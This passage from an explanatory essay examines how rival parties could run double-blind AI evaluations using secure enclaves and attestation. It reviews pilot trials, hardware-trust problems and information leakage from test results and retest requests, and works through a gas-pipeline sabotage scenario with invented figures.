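2. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a new encryption key that the enclave has just made. Data encrypted with that key can be read only inside this enclave.
3. Each party builds the software from its public source code, or asks somebody it trusts to do so, and works out what the hashes should be.
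4. It checks the signature and compares the hashes. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, which shows that the report is not an old one.

A party sends its secrets only if everything matches. The full test then runs as follows:

1. The owner prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
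3. Both sides check the attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and may black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they have agreed.

Blacked-out code could in principle copy the questions and send them out. To prevent this, another program checks that the blacked-out code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can communicate with the outside. The list can be public because simple operations such as adding two sets of numbers are not trade secrets.

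The owner still knows who asked for the test and when. If it hosts the enclave, it can also see how long the test ran, which may give it an idea of the tester's token budget.

### What the trials achieved

| | Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Google and partners, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not given |
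| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unreleased prompts |
| Speed | Under two hours | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics chip | Less than 5% overhead claimed, not measured |
| Main weakness | Each side could see some of the other's design | Slow, and limited to small models | The tester could not inspect all of Google's code |

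The first trial used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit organisation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code but not its dataset, and AISI could see the model's architecture but not its parameters. The model and the dataset were both public, so neither side risked exposing secret information.

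In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's servers that releases only a single overall score from the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, a 48-fold difference. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches their figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown also came from the processor, since the same number of cores ran at only 2.04 tokens a second without the enclave. They expect an overhead as small as fivefold on graphics chips that support enclaves.

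Fitting the model into memory required compressing it, which lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. A similar loss would matter more in a test for dangerous capabilities, because it could make a model look safer than it is.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google's pilot in August. It was the first pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that evaluates AI, tested the model with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological hazards. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,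 Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the testers could not see the model's parameters.

But AVERI had to accept some of Google's code without being able to inspect it or check it against an approved list. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system's hashes from its source code. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's attestation report. That may be good enough for partners who mainly want to keep their prompts from accidentally entering training data, but a rival government would be relying on its opponent to check itself.

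The pilot used a single Nvidia chip, but Trask and colleagues say the largest models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need clusters of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enclaves as better suited to limited tasks on one chip until protection for whole clusters is ready. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do. Rivals would presumably take longer to complete both.

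### Would a rival trust the chip?

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not work together against them. The American companies Intel, AMD and Nvidia make the chips, so Beijing would have to consider whether Washington could make them cooperate. Trask and colleagues point out that the manufacturer's lowest-level code is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud provider to target a single customer. This is less reassuring if the adversary is a government, which might be willing to weaken every chip to reach one rival.

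Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on chips from several makers, so that each party can believe the result from the chip it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also puts the model and the questions inside every chip, where a single compromised chip can leak them.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system for rival states that could be added quickly to existing data centres. According to the paper, the system would not need chips that both sides trust, because it relies on physical monitoring and on repeating computations to cross-check the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, considers a more ambitious version. It concludes that serious effort could make it possible within a few years to verify rules on AI in data centres, for example by using a data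 centre that both sides have checked and that can run private computations. Both papers describe designs and do not show that rivals would accept the result.

Zero-knowledge proofs let an owner prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model, which removes most of the need to trust hardware. But they are far slower than enclaves, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the published proposals assume the owner can see the whole test.

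None of these methods shows by itself that the owner has supplied its best model. The owner could load an older or weaker one, and the attestation would still be genuine. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public information was generally not enough to confirm that customers were using the model that had been evaluated. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues lets users check that their answers come from the model that was tested, but this would help only with public services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks of public products miss models that a state runs privately, for example to carry out cyberattacks.

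### What the verdict and a retest disclose

Even if the questions stay hidden, whoever receives the result learns something. A pass or fail conveys at most one bit, but that bit may be the important one, such as whether the model can carry out a particular attack. If only the tester sees the result, the owner can still get strong clues from what the tester does next, such as a sudden order to replace the software in every power station.

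*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that works inside an enclave and answers questions about private data. A limit on the number of questions caps what a hostile questioner could extract at about 80 bits a session. Naming three feared families of tests out of 40 takes only 13.3 bits, though, and the total a questioner could extract grows with every session.

A request to repeat one test discloses more than the original battery did, because it singles out a subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner sees a 10 per cent chance that the tester has secret information about the model's hacking ability. A tester with such information would ask for a second hacking test 60 per cent of the time after a low score, and one without it 5 per cent of the time. After the request, the owner's estimate is

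(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57 per cent.

The two sides could agree beforehand to use a secret lottery that gives each family a one-in-four chance of a retest. If the owner cannot tell these retests from the ones the tester requests, a second hacking test raises the owner's estimate to only about 21 per cent.

Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, so designers can do more than promise to avoid it. But he cautions that this work does not establish filterability, his term for being able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else that monitoring picks up, across a whole agreement with a hostile state. Such a state can combine the verification results with satellite images and information about power use and hiring. Even a series of summary reports might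 reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

### Which inspection practices carry over

| Inspection practice | Equivalent in AI testing | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | A limit on test sessions or questions | It protects the owner, but makes each choice more revealing unless every session covers the full battery |
| Random selection | A draw from a shared pool | It hides the tester's interest, but may miss the capability it fears |
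| International channel | A neutral third party | It hides who asked only if several governments might have |
| Vague wording | A request for "hacking tests", with the questions sealed in an enclave | It works well if the owner can approve the code without reading the questions |

A vague request works better for testing a model than for a challenge inspection, because a sealed test can be precise even if the request is not. But the model's owner may worry that the tester is using the hidden questions to copy the model's skills. Releasing only a single score would ease that worry.

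Random selection also takes less labor when testing AI models. Hiding inspectors' real interest in a warehouse behind extra inspections takes hundreds of inspector-days, but extra tests of a model mostly need computing time. A tester can often run the whole battery of tests, which avoids the risk that a random draw will miss what the tester is looking for.

### A worked choice

Suppose a state fears that a rival's closed model can sabotage the software that controls its gas pipelines. The rival sees a 10 per cent chance that the state has a special reason to worry about pipelines, such as an informant or a serious weakness. A state with such a reason would ask for a pipeline test 80 per cent of the time, and one without it 2 per cent of the time. If the state designs a broad battery itself, it will certainly include pipelines if it has a special reason, and will include them one time in ten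 if it does not. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison:

| Arrangement | Rival's suspicion afterwards | Chance that the test covers pipelines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline test alone, on the rival's servers | 82% | 100% | The rival reads the questions |
| The state's broad battery, on the rival's servers | 53% | 100% | The rival reads the questions |
| The rival runs the same battery itself | 53% | 100% | It may also report a false result |
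| Ten families drawn from an agreed list of 40 that includes pipelines | 10% | 25% | It will probably miss pipelines |
| The state's broad battery, through a third party | 10% if nobody leaks | 100% | Both sides must trust the third party |
| The state's broad battery, in an enclave | 10% | 100% | Both sides must trust the chip |

The enclave looks best, but no trial has involved hostile governments or a model too large for one chip. Until that changes, the state should probably not send its pipeline questions to the rival at all.

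The state can instead use a set of ordinary tests on industrial software as a stand-in for the pipeline test. It first runs both on its own models and the rival's open-weight ones, which it can examine in private. Suppose every model scoring below 60 per cent on the ordinary tests also fails the pipeline test. The state can then include only the ordinary tests in its battery for the closed model. A score of 40 per cent would be reassuring, and a score of 90 per cent would be a reason to strengthen the pipelines' defences.

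The stand-in fails if the rival has trained its model specifically to attack pipelines, because the model could then do well on them and poorly on everything else. If an informant has reported such training, only the exact test would show whether the report is right, and asking for it would put the informant at risk. The state should first repair the pipeline software, which it can do without asking anyone. If it would make the repairs whatever the test found, it has little reason to ask for the test.
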